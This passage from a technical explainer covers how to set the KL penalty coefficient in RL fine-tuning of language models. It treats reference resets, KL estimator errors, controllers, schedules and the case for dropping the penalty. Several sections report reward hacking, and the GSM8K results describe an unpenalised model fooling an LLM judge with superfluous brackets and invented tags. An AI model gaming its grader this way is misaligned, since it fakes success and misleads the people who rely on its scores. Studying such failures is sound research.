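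An experiment on small models is consistent with this. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) counted how many groups with at least one success a run needed to learn. A run with a penalty of β = 1 and divided advantages needed about as many as a run with neither. The division may have offset the penalty, although larger advantages also speed up learning in other ways.

### Resetting the reference

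Some recipes periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the second round multiplies the first round's policy by exp(r/β) again, and after k rounds

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

This is the optimal policy for a single round with coefficient β/k. A run with β = 0.3 therefore has an effective coefficient of 0.06 after five rounds and 0.01 after thirty. It depends on when the developer stops, and falls towards zero if training continues. Song and Zhu analyse the same scheme, with a fixed ratio of penalty to reward in each round.

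If only the optimum mattered, resets would be an awkward way of lowering β. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resets did better than that. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a large reward model as the "gold" standard and training a smaller proxy on its judgements. The table gives the share of test posts on which the gold model preferred the trained model's summary to the reference summary:

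| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reset reference | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, the researchers compared a fixed reference at β = 0.06 with a reference reset every 200 steps at β = 0.3. After 1,200 steps the two runs had similar proxy rewards, roughly as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. No fixed β they tried matched it. A schedule that kept the original reference and lowered the coefficient to β/k in round k beat a constant β but did not match the run with resets either.

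Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the flatness of the solutions found in training. If two nearly identical responses get very different proxy rewards, the proxy is probably wrong about one of them, so a policy that relies on sharp peaks in the proxy reward is likely to be exploiting errors. In their runs, the reward rose quickly after each reset and then levelled off. As training continued, the gradient shrank, the reward became less sensitive to small changes in the weights, and the proxy agreed better with the gold model on the policy's responses. The next round started from a region where the proxy was more accurate.

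Their proof of the link assumes continuous actions and a normally distributed policy, so it doesn't apply directly to text. A more direct test replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the gradient penalty gave the highest win rate at all three model sizes, including 59.2% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 52.8% for a KL penalty. This supports the idea that flatness matters, but resets did less well on AlpacaFarm. They beat the ordinary KL penalty only for the smallest model (17.4% against 16.9%) and lost for the largest (49.2% against 52.8%).

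Resetting the reference policy also has a disadvantage when several responses have equal reward. If training drifts towards one of them, a penalty with a fixed reference keeps pulling the policy back towards the original proportions. After a reset, the penalty pulls the policy towards the drifted proportions instead, so later rounds preserve the drift.

### When the code applies a different penalty

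A KL penalty can enter training as part of the reward or as a separate term in the loss. GRPO does the latter: it estimates the divergence from sampled responses and differentiates the estimate. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that this often gives the wrong gradient, even if the estimate itself is accurate. Writing ρ for π(y)/π_ref(y), the three common estimates are:

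| Name | Estimate | Averages to the KL divergence? | Average gradient when differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | log ρ | Yes | Zero |
| k2 | ½(log ρ)² | Only approximately | Gradient of KL(π, π_ref) |
| k3 | log ρ + 1/ρ − 1 | Yes | Gradient of KL(π_ref, π) |

The KL divergence depends on the policy in two ways, through the log-ratio of each response and through how often the policy gives that response. Differentiating the estimate captures only the first. For k1, the resulting gradient is the average of ∇log π, which is zero because probabilities sum to one. Differentiating k1 therefore adds noise to the gradient but no penalty on average.

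Differentiating k3 gives (1 − 1/ρ)∇log π. The ∇log π term again averages to zero, and the −(1/ρ)∇log π term averages to −Σ π_ref ∇log π, which is the gradient of the forward KL divergence. Tang and Munos call this regularisation incidental. It comes entirely from the 1/ρ − 1 term in k3, which is there to reduce noise. Doubling that term would double the strength of the penalty without changing the average estimate.

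k3 is a popular choice in GRPO code, so many runs that report a reverse KL penalty have in effect used a forward one. In a small example where they could calculate both optima, Tang and Munos found that training with k3 converged to the forward one. The two penalties treat tied responses alike, so the error matters mainly for near-ties and for bad responses.

In long responses, an early token affects the divergence at later tokens. A loss that sums the penalty over tokens leaves out this effect, just as the naive entropy bonus leaves out future entropy. Tang and Munos correct this by weighting each token's gradient by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response.

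*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a partial fix in the training library verl, which reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. This is correct only if the responses come from the current policy. In practice they often come from a slightly older version, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that all the usual configurations it examines are then biased.

This also affects the evidence on resets. Ackermann and colleagues put the standard KL estimate from the TRL library in the loss, a practice that Tang and Munos criticise. The β/k rule holds for the reverse KL penalty but not for the forward one, so some of the gap between resets and a lower β may come from the estimator.

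### Fixed values, controllers and schedules

The usual method is to train with several fixed values and keep the one that does best on some measure other than the training reward. For AlpacaFarm, Ackermann and colleagues tried five values from 0.03 to 0.15 on their 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that 0.1 gave the highest win rate. The search requires a full training run for each value, and the chosen value no longer applies if the reward model's scale changes.

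Ziegler and colleagues avoided this in 2019 by choosing a target for the KL divergence and letting a controller adjust β. The rule, as Lambert describes it, compares the measured divergence K with the target K*:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta_{\text{old}}\,(1 + 0.1\,e),$$

where e is the relative error K/K* − 1, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2.

The controller raises β when the divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below. Each update changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. Runs with different random seeds end up with similar divergences, which makes them easier to compare. The controller also compensates for the reward's scale, so if all rewards become ten times as large, β eventually does too.

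The developer still has to choose the target. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation s, a target of 10 nats corresponds to β ≈ 0.22s. The controller doesn't check whether the reward model is reliable that far from the reference, though the amount of preference data gives a rough guide. Controllers have since become less common. Lambert notes that TRL has removed its version and that open-instruct, another open training library, uses a fixed β of 0.05.

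Some researchers still tune β by hand to reach a target divergence. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) tuned β until the divergence was about 0.1 nats per token, to compare methods at the same distance from the reference. This divergence adds up to about 30 nats over a 300-token response.

The penalty strength β can also follow a schedule. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, to write database queries. Without a penalty, entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in the first 40 steps and accuracy soon levelled off. A second run used β = 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Entropy fell more slowly, and accuracy kept improving well past the point where the first run had stalled. This fits the earlier argument that variety is most at risk while errors are still common,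 but one pair of runs is weak evidence.

### Working back from a target accuracy

With a verifiable reward, a developer can choose the accuracy first. Solving the accuracy formula for β gives the version Dymetman recommends. If the reference is correct with probability q and the target is μ,

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \log\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

Reaching 90% accuracy requires β ≈ 0.23 if the reference model is correct 10% of the time, and β ≈ 0.45 if it is correct half the time. If the reference model already reaches 90%, β is infinite, because no change is necessary. Dymetman concludes that using the same β for different base models mixes up how good the starting model is with how accurate the developer wants the result to be.

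The developer can estimate q by running the checker on a batch of responses from the base model. The estimate need not be precise. If the true value is 10% and a batch of 100 responses gives an estimate of 7% or 13%, β comes out at 0.21 or 0.24.

Differences between prompts are a bigger problem. At β = 0.23, the optimal policy is right 45% of the time on a prompt with q = 1%, 90% of the time with q = 10%, and nearly 99% of the time with q = 50%. Using a separate β for each prompt would equalise the accuracies, but the average KL would be higher for the same average accuracy.

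The formula also shows how low the usual coefficients are. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* gives 0.04 as a common value for verifiable rewards. On the raw reward, a 90% target would require a β that low only if the base model succeeded about once in ten billion attempts. If training reached the optimum, a much stronger penalty would give nearly the same accuracy. It might also make the optimum easier to reach, since Li and colleagues' networks stayed closest to the predicted odds at higher coefficients. Developers may still prefer a low β because a strong penalty slows training, and a run may end before it reaches the optimum.

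### Imitating other values after training

A developer who has trained a model at one β can approximate others without retraining. If π_β is the optimal policy at coefficient β, the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi_{\beta/w}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-w}\,\pi_\beta(y)^{w}.$$

The interpolated policy is the reference policy at w = 0, the optimal policy for twice the original β at w = 0.5, and the trained policy at w = 1. Values of w above 1 approximate the effect of a weaker penalty than the one used in training.

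*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) applies this one token at a time. It takes a weighted average of the two models' logits, the scores that determine next-token probabilities, and samples from the result. Running both models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, so the method is most useful for finding a good β before training a final model. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids the extra time and memory by training a single model to match the mixture.

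Mixing token by token only approximates mixing whole responses. Suppose half of a reference policy's responses start with X, which ends the response and earns nothing. The other half start with Y, and 10% of those continue correctly and earn a reward of 1. Training to the optimum at β = 0.1 and mixing with w = 0.2 to imitate β = 0.5 gives a correct response 37% of the time, compared with 28% for the true optimum at β = 0.5. The trained model usually starts with Y because it nearly always continues correctly from there, and the mixture keeps some of that preference for Y even though it continues correctly less often.

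The trained model's faults also carry over to the mixture. If the reference favours one of two equally good methods by 19 to 1 and training has drifted to 1,000 to 1, mixing whole responses with w = 0.5 gives a ratio of 138 to 1. The true optimum would keep the ratio at 19 to 1.

### Coefficients in recent recipes

The table lists values from work published in 2025 and 2026. Several large-model entries come from other researchers' descriptions of the technical reports.

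| Reward | Model and task | β | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Pythia 1B and 2.8B, summaries | 0.03–0.10 tried | Ackermann and colleagues |
| Preferences | The same, with reference resets | 0.2–0.4 tried | Ackermann and colleagues |
| Preferences | Qwen2.5 0.5B–3B, general instructions | 0.03–0.15 tried | Ackermann and colleagues |
| Verifiable | Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B, school mathematics | 0.05 or 0 | Ackermann and colleagues |
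| Verifiable | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, competition mathematics | 0.0001 | Sabbaghi and colleagues |
| Verifiable | Gemma 4 E4B, database queries | 0.005, then 0.001, then 0 | *ReToolSQL* |
| Verifiable | GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 | No penalty | Ackermann and colleagues |
| Tool use | GLM-5, Kimi K3 and TMax | No penalty | Lambert |

Coefficients for preference-based rewards are mostly between 0.03 and 0.15, while those for verifiable rewards range from 0 to 0.05. The numbers are not fully comparable because reward scales differ. Ackermann and colleagues gave up to 2 points for a correct answer in school mathematics, so their coefficient of 0.05 is equivalent to 0.025 with a maximum reward of 1.

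Ackermann and colleagues list Kimi K2, a large Chinese open-weight model, among the models trained with a KL penalty, but Lambert says that the training recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Both could be right if K2's developers penalised distance from a recent version of the policy instead of from a fixed reference.

### The argument over β = 0

Li and colleagues say that most current recipes set β to zero, citing the papers behind DAPO, Dr. GRPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, three 2025 recipes for training reasoning models. The main argument, as Dymetman summarises it, is that the penalty is needlessly conservative when a model has to learn long chains of reasoning that its base version rarely produces. A checker is also harder to exploit than a reward model, so there is less need to keep the policy where the reward is reliable. And dropping the penalty removes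 the need to run the reference model on every response.

Some evidence suggests that the penalty reduces performance. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement. In his team's work on TMax, a recipe for agents that operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and the team chose β = 0.

Ackermann and colleagues' results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show how much the answer depends on the reward. They trained with either a rule-based checker or a small language model as judge, and measured true accuracy on new problems:

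| Model and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, checker | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 1.5B, checker | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 0.5B, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5B, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the checker, the penalty cost the smaller model 8 percentage points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, training the larger model without a penalty destroyed nearly all its accuracy. The judge could see the correct answer, but the researchers found that an unpenalised model could still fool it with superfluous brackets and invented tags. So the case for β = 0 depends on having a real checker. It doesn't extend to every task where some automatic system assigns the score. (The results for the larger model come from single runs.)

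Another argument for β = 0 is that the penalty is redundant if, as Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal claim, training on a model's own samples already favours solutions close to the starting model. In Lambert's account of their work, forgetting of earlier tasks closely tracked KL(π_ref, π) on the new task (R² = 0.96), and training on the model's own samples fully explained why reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training. Lambert also shows an unpenalised run of OLMo-2-7B in which the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated without exploding, while the reward climbed.

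This is good evidence that reinforcement learning stays *closer* to the starting model than supervised training does. It is much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning finds the *closest* policy that solves the task, and the unpenalised runs by Li and colleagues ended far from that policy. The distinction matters for variety because a model that always gives one particular solution can be closer to the starting model than a supervised model is, but still much further from it than the closest policy.

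Several of the newest recipes for tool use apply a different kind of regularisation, ignoring tokens on which the policy being trained differs too much from the one that produced the samples. Lambert explains that the two policies diverge because of long tasks with many turns, responses from slightly outdated policies and numerical differences between the software for generation and for training. In TMax, instability was absent below 5 turns and increased beyond 10. Ignoring these tokens limits the size of each update, but it doesn't replace the KL penalty's effect on the optimum, because many small updates can still take the policy anywhere.

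### How much divergence helps later training?

Developers often fine-tune a model again after RLHF, which can undo what it learned. Sabbaghi and colleagues looked for policies that would survive this. Their method, FRPO, maximises the lowest average reward that any policy within a given KL divergence of the trained one could have. For small divergences K, that lowest average is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \sqrt{2K\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(r)},$$

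so the method favours policies whose responses all get similar rewards. They still subtract an ordinary KL penalty, which raises the question of how strong it should be.

In their safety training, a smaller β gave models that kept more of their safety reward after later fine-tuning. They attribute this to a strong penalty leaving too little room to find a policy with consistent rewards. They considered only values of β that left the model's helpfulness and entropy intact.

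They showed this only for FRPO, but by the same reasoning ordinary training might benefit too. At worst, later fine-tuning with a divergence of 0.1 nats could reduce a policy's accuracy from 90% to 74%, but from 99.9% only to 96%. A lower β raises the optimal policy's accuracy, so the same divergence can reduce that accuracy less.

This is compatible with the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that a larger divergence goes with more forgetting. They measured the loss of abilities the model had before training, while Sabbaghi and colleagues measured how well the newly trained behaviour lasted afterwards. A lower β could help the new behaviour last but also make the model lose more of its earlier abilities.

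The choice of training algorithm also matters more than the coefficient here. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained mathematics models with GRPO and FRPO, both at β = 0.0001, and each reached 73.0% on a standard test. After further training on code, the GRPO model's score fell to 42.3% and the best FRPO model's to 64.5%.
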